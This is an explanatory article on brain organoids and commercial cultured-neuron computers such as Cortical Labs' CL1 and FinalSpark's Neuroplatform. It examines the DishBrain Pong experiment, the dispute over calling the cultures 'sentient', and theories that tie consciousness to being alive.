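# Brain organoids and cultured-neuron processors: could computers made of living neurons be conscious?

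## How living neurons are grown, wired and sold as computers

A brain organoid is a cluster of neural tissue, up to a few millimetres wide, that organises itself from stem cells in a laboratory. Biologists use organoids to study how the human brain forms and what goes wrong in its diseases. A cultured-neuron processor is a device that computes by stimulating living neurons and reading their activity. The neurons may form an organoid or a flat layer on a chip. Two companies now offer such devices commercially: Cortical Labs in Melbourne, whose neurons became known in 2022 for playing the video game Pong, and FinalSpark in Vevey, Switzerland. Customers who know some of the programming language Python can use a browser to send electrical pulses to human neurons on another continent and read the neurons' responses.

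A rack of cultured neurons is a computer, in that it takes inputs and returns outputs under a program's control, but it produces those outputs partly through living human tissue. Some philosophers and neuroscientists deny that ordinary computers are conscious because they are not alive, but that reason does not settle whether this kind of computer could be conscious. Anyone who holds that neurons can support experience and silicon cannot has to explain which features of neurons matter, and whether a few hundred thousand neurons on a chip still have them.

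### From a skin cell to a neuron

Researchers often start with a skin or blood sample from an adult donor. They reprogram the donor's cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which, like the cells of an early embryo, can turn into almost any tissue in the body. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto first did this with mouse cells in 2006, by adding four genes that are active in embryonic cells. Researchers did the same with human cells a year later. Embryonic stem cells also work, but reprogramming avoids the ethical objections to using embryos and produces neurons that carry a particular person's genes.

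Stem cells turn into neurons mostly in response to the right chemical signals, supplied in the right order. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes FinalSpark's method. Technicians thaw neural stem cells, which are already part of the way to becoming brain tissue, and let them multiply in flasks. They then induce the cells to form balls, add two growth factors (GDNF and BDNF) that make the cells specialise, and keep the dishes moving on a shaker. At about twelve weeks, the balls contain many branching neurons along with the brain's supporting cells, and a technician places them by hand on electrodes. The neurons grow branches and form connections on their own, which makes them attractive as a computing material but also causes much of the difficulty in using them.

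### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

The simplest preparation is a neural culture, a layer of neurons spread over the bottom of a dish or the surface of a chip. The cells sit close to the nutrient fluid and the electrodes, so they are easy to feed and record from, but the culture lacks the brain's three-dimensional structure.

In a brain organoid, cells organize themselves in three dimensions into some of the cell types and layers of a developing brain. Madeline Lancaster's group produced the first cerebral organoids from human stem cells in 2013 by growing balls of cells in a protein gel inside a rotating vessel. Other laboratories have since developed ways to grow tissue that resembles particular brain regions, including the hippocampus, thalamus and cerebellum (reviewed in *Advances in organoid imaging and automated morphometric analysis*).

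Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues (2023) report in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* that the brain organoids produced at their Johns Hopkins University centre are less than half a millimetre across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. Other groups have grown organoids 3 to 5 millimetres across. By contrast, a human fetus at twelve weeks has about three billion cells in the developing neocortex alone. Organoid tissue is more like a brain in some other respects. Its cells are packed about as densely, and about 40% of its axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons, have an insulating sheath of myelin, compared with 50% in the human brain.

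The supply of oxygen and nutrients limits how large organoids can grow. Most organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surrounding fluid, and Smirnova and colleagues put the reach of this diffusion at about 300 micrometres. Beyond that depth, cells starve and the core dies. The centre of a sphere half a millimetre across is 250 micrometres from the surface, just within reach, but about half the volume of a 3-millimetre sphere lies too deep, as does about two thirds of a 5-millimetre one. Bioengineers are trying to get round the problem with microfluidics, networks of tiny channels that would carry fluid into the tissue as blood vessels do.

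Age limits organoids less than size does. Tangermann's *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (2026) reports that an international team has kept human brain organoids alive for five years to study how they age. Organoids that survive for years keep maturing through several stages of early brain development, according to the Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

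A single organoid lacks the brain's division into regions that exchange signals, and the layout of its cells varies between specimens. To address the first problem, researchers join two or more organoids, usually modelling different brain regions, so that they form connections. The result is called an assembloid. The review *Human Brain Organoids* uses the term more broadly, to include an organoid combined with other specialised cells, such as immune cells. Biologists build assembloids to watch neurons migrate between regions and form circuits that connect them.

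The flat culture in a Cortical Labs machine holds about 800,000 neurons, according to most reports. That is several times as many cells as a half-millimetre organoid contains, but the culture lacks the organoid's architecture. A theory of consciousness that emphasises the number of neurons would therefore rank the two devices differently from one that emphasises their arrangement.

### Spikes, electrodes and the closed loop

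A neuron signals by firing a spike, a reversal of the voltage across its membrane that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the axon. At the end of the axon the spike reaches a synapse, a junction with another neuron, where it releases a chemical that makes the other neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the activity that passes through them. Neuroscientists regard this plasticity as the main mechanism of learning and memory, and anyone who wants to train a dish of neurons hopes to exploit it.

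The contact between tissue and computer is usually a multi-electrode array, a chip with a grid of electrodes that can both stimulate neurons and record from them. On FinalSpark's arrays each organoid sits on eight electrodes. Each electrode measures the voltage 30,000 times a second, and software has to pick out the spikes from the background noise. Jordan and colleagues set the threshold like this:

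T = 6 × median(σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the voltage over a 30-millisecond window, and the software takes the median of 101 such windows, or about three seconds of recording. A burst of spikes inflates σ in a few windows, which would raise the average but barely changes the median. Whenever the voltage crosses T, the system counts a spike and stores three milliseconds of signal around the crossing.

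Eight electrodes capture little of the activity of tens of thousands of cells. An organoid resting on a flat chip touches it only at the bottom, and each electrode detects only nearby activity. Smirnova and colleagues are among those developing soft shells that fold around an organoid and record from its whole surface. They also consider growing organoids around the needle-shaped silicon probes that neuroscientists use in mice, and estimate that one probe would be close enough to detect about 14% of the cells in an organoid a millimetre wide.

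To compute, the device also needs rules for encoding task information as electrical pulses and decoding recorded activity into outputs. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) did both on FinalSpark's platform. They slid a touch sensor on a robot arm across raised Braille letters in Bristol, and their software converted the place, timing and strength of the contact into pulses on the organoid's eight electrodes. The software then counted the spikes on each electrode from 10 to 510 milliseconds after stimulation began, leaving out the first 10 milliseconds because the pulse contaminates the recording. A conventional statistical classifier identified the letter from the eight counts.

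That arrangement is an open loop, because the tissue's response has no effect on what it receives next. In a closed loop, the response changes the next input. Suppose a simulated cart is rolling down a corridor. The software sends pulses to electrodes on the left side of the culture, faster as the cart nears the left wall, and does the same on the right side for the right wall. Every fraction of a second, it counts the spikes in two other patches of tissue, one for each direction, and steers towards the side with more. Steering changes the cart's distance from the walls, which changes the next pulses. The neurons' activity therefore affects their own input, roughly as an animal's movements affect what it sees. Experimenters can try to train the culture by having the software deliver one kind of stimulation after a crash and another after a clear run.

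The standard method of training artificial neural networks can't be used on living neurons. Jordan and colleagues describe a network's output as O = T(I, S), where I is the input, S stands for all the network's adjustable parameters and T is the function that links them. Training an artificial network means searching for the S that brings O closest to the desired output. With living neurons, nobody can set S, because there is no way to adjust synapses one by one, and T is unknown and keeps shifting as the tissue changes. Experimenters can only act on the tissue from outside and look for patterns of stimulation that push it in the desired direction. FinalSpark also offers a chemical method, in which ultraviolet light breaks open molecular "cages" in the fluid and releases a substance such as dopamine at a chosen moment.

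### Intelligence, consciousness and sentience

Much of the argument about these devices goes wrong because people slide between three words.

A system has some intelligence if it can solve problems or adapt its behaviour to reach a goal, which an observer can test from the outside. Learning is also defined by performance. For Smirnova and colleagues, an organoid has learned when it shows a given response to a given pattern of stimulation more often and retains that response. Researchers can check this by recording the organoid's spikes with electrodes.

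Consciousness is subjective experience of any kind. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Intelligence does not obviously imply consciousness. Most people think a chess program experiences nothing, even though it plays well. A newborn baby can solve hardly any problems but presumably feels hunger. So showing that a culture of neurons has learned a task, or has failed to learn one, does not settle whether it experiences anything.

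The word "sentience" has two meanings. In ethics it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, which would give people a reason to worry about a dish of neurons. Anything sentient in this sense is also conscious. Some neuroscientists use the word to mean responsiveness to sensory input. Smirnova and colleagues explicitly use it this way and distinguish it from consciousness. An organoid that fires when an electrode stimulates it is sentient in this second sense, whether or not it feels anything. A reader who assumes the ethical meaning will mistake a finding about electrical responses for one about feelings. Smirnova and colleagues also caution that words like "cognition" and "intelligence" do not transfer directly to simple cell cultures, and say that they mean only the basic functions that underlie the human capacities.

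### The organoid intelligence programme

Organoid intelligence is a research programme that aims to get learning, memory and computation from brain organoids. Its first community formed at a workshop in February 2022, and Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues set out the plan a year later. Researchers had already used cultured neurons to control simple robots, and the Pong experiment had put a flat layer of cortical neurons in a closed loop. But as far as the group knew, nobody had yet used organoids as learning systems. They expected organoids to do better than flat cultures because organoids have denser tissue, myelin and a richer mix of cells. Cortical Labs was one of the institutions behind the paper, so the academic and commercial programmes overlapped from the start.

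The plan begins with bigger organoids of about 10 million neural cells, kept alive by microfluidic channels and surrounded by electrodes. The group would then train them through feedback and use machine learning to interpret the recordings. Later steps would link an organoid to sensors and machines, to a retinal organoid that responds to light, and eventually to other organoids. Organoids grown from the cells of people with Alzheimer's disease or autism might also show how those conditions affect learning at the level of cells, and would give drug developers human tissue to test on. Smirnova and colleagues state that they aim to recreate only functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness.

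Their case for computing with neurons rests on the brain's efficient use of energy and data. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer when they wrote, drew 21 megawatts to perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. By a rough estimate, the human brain does a comparable amount of processing on 20 watts, a millionth of the power. People also learn a simple task, judging whether two things are the same or different, from around ten examples, whereas machine-learning systems in 2018 still failed at it after ten million. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games, which would take a person playing five hours a day more than 175 years to play. When a machine needs both more power and more examples, the two disadvantages multiply. AlphaGo's training consumed about as much energy as an active adult's body does in a decade.

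Both companies use a version of this argument to sell their products. FinalSpark (2023) cites an estimate by Kwabena Boahen of Stanford University that matching the brain's efficiency in silicon would take 10 megawatts, and Cortical Labs advertises neural systems that need minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks.

This is a fairly strong argument about brains, though the machine-learning figures are old. It is weaker when applied to organoids. The 20 watts power a whole adult brain, with 86 billion neurons arranged by evolution and years of development, and nobody has shown that 100,000 cells without that arrangement would be proportionally as efficient. The figures on data have a similar problem, because an adult who learns a task from ten examples has a lifetime of earlier learning that a fresh culture lacks. Smirnova and colleagues concede part of this. They note that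 a real system's power demands would differ greatly from those of a human body, since cell culture uses a lot of energy relative to the tiny organoids it sustains, and they offer the comparison with computers only to illustrate how efficient the brain is.

### The CL1 and its data centres

Cortical Labs launched its first product, the CL1, in March 2025. The machine is about the size of a shoebox and contains human neurons, grown from reprogrammed adult cells, spread across a silicon chip. A pump circulates nutrient fluid, and the system filters out waste and controls the temperature, according to Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. The company's operating system, biOS, runs a closed loop in which it simulates a world, sends the neurons information about it as electrical pulses, and changes the world in response to their spikes. The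 CL1 has 59 inputs, up from 8 in the company's earlier Pong-playing prototype, and its delay is under one millisecond, down from five, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*.

The launch price was $35,000 for one unit, or $20,000 each for a rack of 30. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reported that customers could also rent remote access for $300 a week. The company says the neurons live for up to six months, after which a buyer needs new ones. No one knows how to copy the synapses that store what a culture has learned, so that learning can't be transferred to the replacement the way a conventional program can be copied to a new machine.

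The number of neurons in a unit is less certain than its price, and published figures differ by a factor of four. TechRadar gives about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons across 20 units, which works out to the same figure. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), which describes the same rack, gives about 200,000 per unit. Both figures are tiny compared with the number of neurons in a human brain.

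In 2026 the business moved from single boxes towards data centres. Tarre (2026) reported in *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* that by late April Cortical Labs had opened its remote service, Cortical Cloud, to the public and had 120 units running in Melbourne. A second site followed in Singapore, where the National University of Singapore's medical school hosts a rack of 20 units and grows the cells for it. NUS Medicine (2026) showed the rack to about 80 guests on 6 August. The data-centre operator DayOne, which is paying for the project, has raised the possibility of expanding to 1,000 units in one of its own buildings if the technology is proven and regulators agree. Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, presents the machines as a supplement to AI where data is scarce, and names drug discovery, robotics and fraud detection as possible uses. Bloomberg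 Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as years or decades away from competing with mainstream chips.

The newest system is HIVE, a set of 15 linked CL1s that Cortical Labs unveiled in Washington in late October 2026 at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) relays the company's report that groups of neurons in different machines appeared to take on different parts of a task, though nobody had trained them to specialise.

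The selling point is low electricity use, though the company's figures do not quite agree. Cortical Labs puts a unit at about 25 watts and a full rack at 800 to 1,000 watts, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026). In April the figure was 600 watts for a rack of 20. All of these are far below the tens of kilowatts that a dense rack of AI chips can draw. But efficiency also depends on how much work the machine does with that power, and as of October Nexithon Technologies could find no published benchmark for the energy claim. By a crude comparison, a CL1 running 800,000 neurons on 25 watts uses more than 100,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain. Presumably almost all of that goes to pumps, heating and electronics, and the power per neuron would fall if one machine could support much more tissue.

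### FinalSpark's rented organoids

FinalSpark keeps organoids in its own laboratory and lets researchers experiment on them over the internet, through a system called the Neuroplatform, rather than selling hardware. In 2024, Jordan and colleagues described the platform as having four electrode arrays with four organoids each. The organoids sit on a permeable membrane with nutrient fluid flowing beneath it and humid air above. Pumps circulate the fluid and replace it on a schedule, and cameras image the organoids from below to detect dying tissue, bubbles or an organoid that has drifted off its electrodes. Users write Python programs that control the pulses and read the spikes, and an experiment can run day and night without anyone in the room.

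An organoid can last more than 100 days under these conditions, and for years if it stays on the shaker without electrodes. When one dies or stops responding, staff replace it, which takes about an hour. In the three years before the 2024 paper, FinalSpark used more than 1,000 organoids on the platform and collected over 18 terabytes of data. By late 2026 the archive had passed 30 terabytes, and the company gives researchers the data for free.

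FinalSpark has raised its prices since it began charging. Academic users at first paid $500 a month for access to four shared organoids, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain organoid bioprocessors now available to rent for $500 per month*. In May 2026 FinalSpark's *Instant Access to Human Neurons* listed university access at $1,000 a month and up, plus a set-up fee of the same amount, with free access for selected projects. By November the company had replaced the price list with a choice between shared organoids and a dedicated set of four. Its users include groups at the universities of Bristol and Exeter and at the Technical University of Munich. Several of them say they could not have done this work without the service, because robotics and mathematics departments lack the staff and equipment to keep neural tissue alive.

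## The claim that a Pong-playing culture was sentient

Cortical Labs became known for DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons on a chip moved the paddle in a simplified version of Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, a title that makes two claims. The experiment could test whether the neurons learned, because that is a claim about behaviour. The claim that they exhibited sentience is harder to assess because it depends on what the word means, and thirty neuroscientists objected to it in the same journal in March 2023. Both the training method and the definition of sentience came from a theory of how brains work by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and a member of the team.

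### The cells and the court

Some of the cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos, with about 800,000 cells on each chip, and others from human stem cells, with about a million. The mouse neurons were ready for the game after about ten days and the human neurons after about eighty. Each chip had some 26,000 electrodes in an area of eight square millimetres. The hardware could record from only 1,024 of them at a time, and in practice the team could separately control only eight to send pulses to the neurons.

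Those eight electrodes sat in what the team called the sensory area. About 400 electrodes elsewhere on the chip recorded from two "motor regions", one for moving the paddle up and one for moving it down. These names refer to areas on the software's map of the chip, not to structures in the tissue. The neurons had spread across the surface at random and the map was the same for every culture, so a culture could improve only if its firing changed to suit the map.

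The ball existed only in software, which signalled its position to the neurons with electrical pulses. The software chose which electrode to use based on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and it raised the pulse rate as the ball got nearer, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's end of the court. Cultures played worse in an early pilot that used only the choice of electrode.

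Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in the two motor regions and moved the paddle in the direction of the more active one. Few cultures fire evenly, and an uneven one would have sent the paddle straight to one edge, so the software also scaled each region's activity towards 20 spikes a second. The rest of the decoding did not adapt to the culture. Any improvement in DishBrain therefore had to come from the tissue or from a flaw in the equipment, whereas in the Braille experiment on FinalSpark's platform, a trained classifier helped identify the letters.

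Such flaws are easy to introduce. During the pilot studies, chips without cells appeared to play too well, and the team suspected that the software was counting its own pulses as spikes. They eventually made the software ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

### One rally, step by step

Suppose the ball is near the far wall and somewhat above the paddle. Four times a second, the software sends a weak pulse of 75 millivolts to the electrode assigned to that offset. Nearby neurons that were already close to firing may fire, and their activity spreads along the connections the culture has grown. If this produces more spikes in the "up" region than in the "down" region, the paddle moves up. The ball is now nearly level with the paddle, so the next pulses come from a different electrode. The neurons' firing has therefore changed their own input. As the ball approaches, the pulse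 rate rises towards 40 a second.

If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes deliver the same ten pulses together in a tenth of a second, and the rally continues. If the paddle misses, the rally ends and the neurons receive four seconds of pulses on random electrodes at random times. These pulses have twice the voltage, which in theory is enough to make a cell fire whatever state it is in. After four more seconds without stimulation, a new ball starts in a random direction.

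Neither signal resembles an ordinary reward or punishment. The team released no dopamine, and the neurons had no hunger to satisfy. What was supposed to matter was predictability: the burst after a hit is the same every time, while the pulses after a miss have no pattern. (The two signals also differ in voltage, rate and duration, which complicates the interpretation.)

### Why noise might teach neurons anything

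The team expected this to work because of Friston's free energy principle, the proposal that systems which persist act so as to reduce the surprise in their sensory input. "Surprise" here is a quantity, also called surprisal, which measures how improbable a state is for the kind of system in question:

I(π) = −ln p(π)

The symbol π stands for the system's own states, including its sensory input. Surprisal is about 0.7 for a state with a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a state with a probability of one in a hundred. Lying on a riverbank is a high-surprisal state for a fish, regardless of what the fish feels, and fish that often ended up there would soon die.

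An organism can't work out its surprisal directly, because it would have to know every way in which the world could have produced its input. Friston's solution is a quantity called variational free energy, which sets an upper limit on surprisal. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, define it in a way that amounts to this:

F(π) = I(π) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η|π)]

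Here η is the state of the outside world, and q(η) is the system's guess about η, which its internal states encode. D measures how far this guess is from the best available guess given π. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

A system can lower F by improving its guess, which shrinks D, or by acting so that its input becomes less surprising, which shrinks I. For example, someone who believes a room is warm and then feels a draught can give up the belief or shut the window. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference. The "beliefs" in the theory are probability distributions, which a system can have without thinking.

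A culture can't learn to predict random pulses, because they have no pattern, but it can still act. If it behaves as the principle describes, its firing should drift towards whatever keeps the paddle in front of the ball, because that brings fewer random pulses.

Success at Pong would still support the free energy principle less than it might seem to. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), an exposition of the theory, describes the principle as almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. As mathematics, the principle can't be falsified, though a claim that some class of real systems fits its assumptions may be falsifiable. DishBrain therefore tested a narrower hypothesis, that cortical neurons in a dish would behave as if to avoid noise.

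Kagan and colleagues also suggest how ordinary plasticity could produce the effect. Rapid, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise the synapses active at the time, and random pulses after a miss may destabilise them. Kagan and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, but a reader could accept the mechanism without accepting the free energy principle.

### What the cultures did

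Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen. The main experiment had 239 sessions with mouse or human cultures and 160 with controls. The controls were chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle with their spikes but received no stimulation, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. In a further test, human kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, showed no learning.

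The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The team also counted aces, where the paddle missed the first ball, and long rallies, with more than three hits. Both the mouse and the human cultures had longer rallies and fewer aces as a session went on, while no control group improved on either measure. By the last fifteen minutes, both had longer average rallies than every control group. Extra movement does not explain this, because the noise-driven paddle moved the most and played no better than the other controls.

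The human cultures' average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains (calculated from the reported t = 10.44 over 138 sessions), which statisticians conventionally call a large effect. The cultures still didn't play well, since four hits in a row counted as a long rally.

The human cultures also improved partly because they began so badly. In the first five minutes they did worse than chips with no cells on them, which Kagan and colleagues attributed to poor initial control or perhaps to exploration. By the end they had no more long rallies than the empty chips or the resting cultures, although the mouse cultures had more than both. The human sessions came from just 11 cultures and the mouse sessions from nine. The significance tests seem to count each session as a separate observation, so they probably overstate how confident we can be that a new culture would do the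 same.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that feedback mattered, because every group in it consisted of living neurons that received the same information about the ball. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For others, the software stopped all stimulation after a miss, then served a new ball in a random direction. For the rest, nothing marked a miss, and the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. Over 486 sessions, only the cultures with the usual feedback improved between the start and the end of a session. The cultures that got silence did worse than those but better than the cultures that got no feedback, so information about the ball apparently did not help a culture unless its own activity had consequences.

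The groups received different patterns of electrical stimulation, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't fully separate learning from the direct effects of the current. Later experiments have used tighter controls to try to separate the two.

The team also looked for surprise inside the tissue. They divided the chip into 18 patches and calculated how unpredictable the firing in each was, using the entropy formula

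H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a spike in a given time bin. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. But it rose even further after silence, which taught the cultures less. If the cultures were simply learning to avoid disorder in their own firing, silence should have taught them more. Kagan and colleagues reply that disorder in the firing need not match disorder in the input. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

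The cultures appeared to relearn the game in every session, and the team found no robust improvement from one day to the next.

### What the paper means by "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took the quoted phrase from Friston and colleagues, who say they do not mean the capacity for subjective experience.

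The definition of sentience in that earlier work is easy to meet. It relies on a Markov blanket, the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. If some of these states are sensory, the states inside the system respond to them, and the system counts as sentient. In a culture playing Pong, the incoming pulses and the spikes in the motor regions roughly form the blanket, because the game and the rest of the tissue influence each other only through them. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, describes sentience in this weak sense as following from the existence of the blanket.

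A thermostat seems to meet that standard, and so does a culture that has never played Pong. The Pong results would then be irrelevant to whether the neurons were sentient. The word "adaptive" in the DishBrain paper makes the standard somewhat stricter. Kagan and colleagues require a system to learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and to infer from its input when to act. Learning to play is evidence of that, if one accepts their account of what the neurons were doing.

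Plenty of software also meets the stricter standard. Scientific American pointed out when the paper appeared that Google DeepMind's algorithms had mastered Pong years earlier. Kagan told reporters that the team could find no better word than "sentient" for a device that takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. A post on the ethics blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre objected that the same description fits many AI systems. Someone who accepts the functional definition can call the culture sentient, but must then call a Pong-playing program sentient too, and the definition doesn't show whether either of them feels anything.

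### The objection and the reply

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the Pong paper's conclusion that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists and argued that it was legitimate. Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the French research institute Inserm wrote the letter. The other 28 people named on it, listed as "signers", commented on the draft.

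Few critics disputed that the result was interesting. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was "super cool" but unsurprising, since neuronal networks learn this way in the brain. She said the dishes showed simple circuit responses. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society with a neurology blog, called Pong a metaphor that the experimenters had imposed on stimulus and response. A programmer could have displayed the same pulses and spikes in hundreds of other ways.

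The team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied wanting to oversell and said that their use of "sentience" was "deflationary". In the literature on the free energy principle, ordinary mental words have mathematical meanings. Surprise is self-information, uncertainty is entropy, and a belief is a probability distribution. The team treated "sentience" as another technical term, which they had defined in the published version after comments on an earlier draft. They added that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and that theirs agreed with many of them. They conceded that their introduction had left out some earlier work and agreed that misunderstandings should not fuel the ethical debate.

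The paper defines sentience in its introduction, but the title uses the word without defining it, and the abstract doesn't mention sentience. The company's publicity didn't play down the work either. *Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of DishBrain by Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), quotes a 2021 post in which Cortical Labs described its creation as "an entirely new mode of being" and invoked "the promethean fire of the human mind".

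The technical meaning is also less settled than the reply implies. Kagan and colleagues say that other researchers had found their formal definitions useful, and cite Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, as an example. But that paper uses "sentience" in a different sense, defining it as the capacity to perceive stimuli and to form a feeling that guides the response. The paper separates this capacity from the conscious experience of a feeling, but still requires more than responsiveness.

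Both sides wanted clearer language, and the reply proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agreed on standard terms. A year later, in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) judged that a glossary in every paper would burden readers, and invited researchers from many disciplines to agree on a vocabulary together. They suggested that authors flag whether they are using a term empirically, for something measurable, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for something subjective. "Learning" could be used empirically, while "phenomenal consciousness" would usually be qualitative because nobody has a robust measure of it. Participants would answer surveys anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds, with a weighted vote on any term they still disagreed on.

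Such a flag in the title of the DishBrain paper might have prevented much of the dispute, but agreement on terms would not show whether a culture has experiences. Some writers have dropped the word "sentience". Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids it because it causes confusion, and gives the DishBrain papers as examples of its use to mean only responsiveness.

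### From response to experience

The data support the claim that cultures of cortical neurons changed their firing within minutes, depending on the feedback they received, in a way that kept the paddle in front of the ball more often. This can be said without any of the disputed terms. Calling the change "goal-directed" is reasonable if the goal is understood to be the experimenters', and Kagan and colleagues themselves write of an "externally defined" goal. "Embodied" is more contentious because it depends on whether a simulated court can take the place of a body.

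Inferring experience from this behaviour takes a further premise. If adaptive behaviour of this kind were enough for experience, the Pong programs would have experiences too, which few people who think the neurons might be conscious would accept. A weaker premise is that the behaviour is evidence of experience, much as people treat a rat's learning to avoid a shock as evidence that the shock hurts. But a rat also has a whole nervous system, a body that the shock can injure, and close evolutionary relatives who can describe their pain. A culture shares the rat's cell types but lacks most of these features, so avoidance alone is much weaker evidence in its case.

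A theory of consciousness could supply the missing premise, and Milford and colleagues show that one is available. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, traces feelings to the same quantity that DishBrain was supposed to minimise. On the view that he and Friston developed, uncertainty feels unpleasant as it rises and pleasant as it falls. If that applied to the cultures, the experiment would have trained the neurons by making them suffer slightly during the four seconds of noise after every miss.

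This is an awkward result for a team that included Friston, but it doesn't follow from the data. Solms locates the function in brainstem nuclei that keep the body's vital variables within safe limits, and a layer of cortical cells has neither these nuclei nor a body to regulate. *What Is Consciousness* (2021) describes another of Friston's proposals, which limits consciousness to systems that infer causes far into the past and future, deeply enough to model themselves. The Pong results can be explained without such a model. Milford and colleagues themselves find no clear evidence of suffering and doubt that a million neurons are complex enough for experience. They worry more about later versions, and would limit the number and types of neurons that researchers may use.

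Kagan has never claimed that the cultures were conscious. Months before the final DishBrain paper came out, Kagan, Duc and colleagues (2022) argued in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* that sentience in their sense is not sufficient for consciousness. Their example was blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing. They compared the complexity of the cultures to that of Hydrozoa, the group of simple animals that includes the freshwater hydra.

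Blindsight shows that a response can occur without a reported experience, so playing Pong is not evidence enough that a culture feels something, though it may still do so. Kagan and colleagues end their commentary by praising neural organoids as a research model "that does not experience suffering". Earlier in the same closing section, they ask for more adequate techniques for evaluating consciousness in such tissue. Without those techniques, they had no way to check whether organoids suffer.

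## Theories that make life a condition of experience

A culture of neurons and a computer program can both play Pong, but only the culture is alive. Several philosophers and biologists think this difference matters because experience arises from the work an organism does to stay alive. On their view, a machine that does no such work has no experience, however intelligent it is. They disagree about which feature of life is the important one. This disagreement matters much more for neurons on a chip, which have some of the proposed features, than for a chatbot, which has none.

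### What a cell does and a factory doesn't

Much of this tradition starts from a definition of life that two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed in the early 1970s. They called a system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing", if it continually produces its own components and the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A biologist can test for this by checking whether the system has a boundary that lets only some things through, whether reactions inside the boundary make the system's components, and whether the boundary and the reactions depend on each other.

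For a cell, the answer to each question is yes. Its enzymes make the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on reacting. The cell takes in food and gets rid of waste, but it builds itself. A car factory turns steel into cars, but people have to build and repair the factory. Maturana and Varela call such a system allopoietic, or "other-producing", and a laptop is normally allopoietic too.

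The definition of autopoiesis fits single cells best. An animal consists of autopoietic cells, but it is less clear that the whole animal is autopoietic in the same sense. Varela later applied a looser notion, operational closure, to systems such as the nervous system, whose processes sustain one another without a membrane around them. Whether a clump of tissue meets a theory's requirement for life therefore depends largely on whether the theory requires living parts or a living whole.

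The definition of autopoiesis doesn't mention feeling, but the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had already proposed a connection in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter, while an organism has to keep replacing its matter and dies if it stops. Jonas wrote, "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence," a line Anil Seth quotes at the start of his own argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

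Jonas concluded that an organism has a stake in what happens to it, and that even simple life has some inwardness. He based this partly on introspection. People feel hunger when they need food, and Jonas thought that an observer with no body would never guess this from the chemistry. That may be a reason to look for experience in living things, but it doesn't show that a yeast cell has any, because people have brains as well as metabolisms.

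### From staying alive to having a mind

In his book *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson, a philosopher who had worked with Varela, developed these ideas into the thesis that life and mind are continuous. He argued that a mind's organisation is an enriched version of the organisation found in any living thing. A standard example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Sugar is food only for something whose metabolism can use it, so the bacterium, by keeping itself going, gives the sugar a significance it wouldn't otherwise have. Thompson calls this sense-making. In some bacteria the link to metabolism seems quite direct, because they steer by a chemical's effect on their own energy supply.

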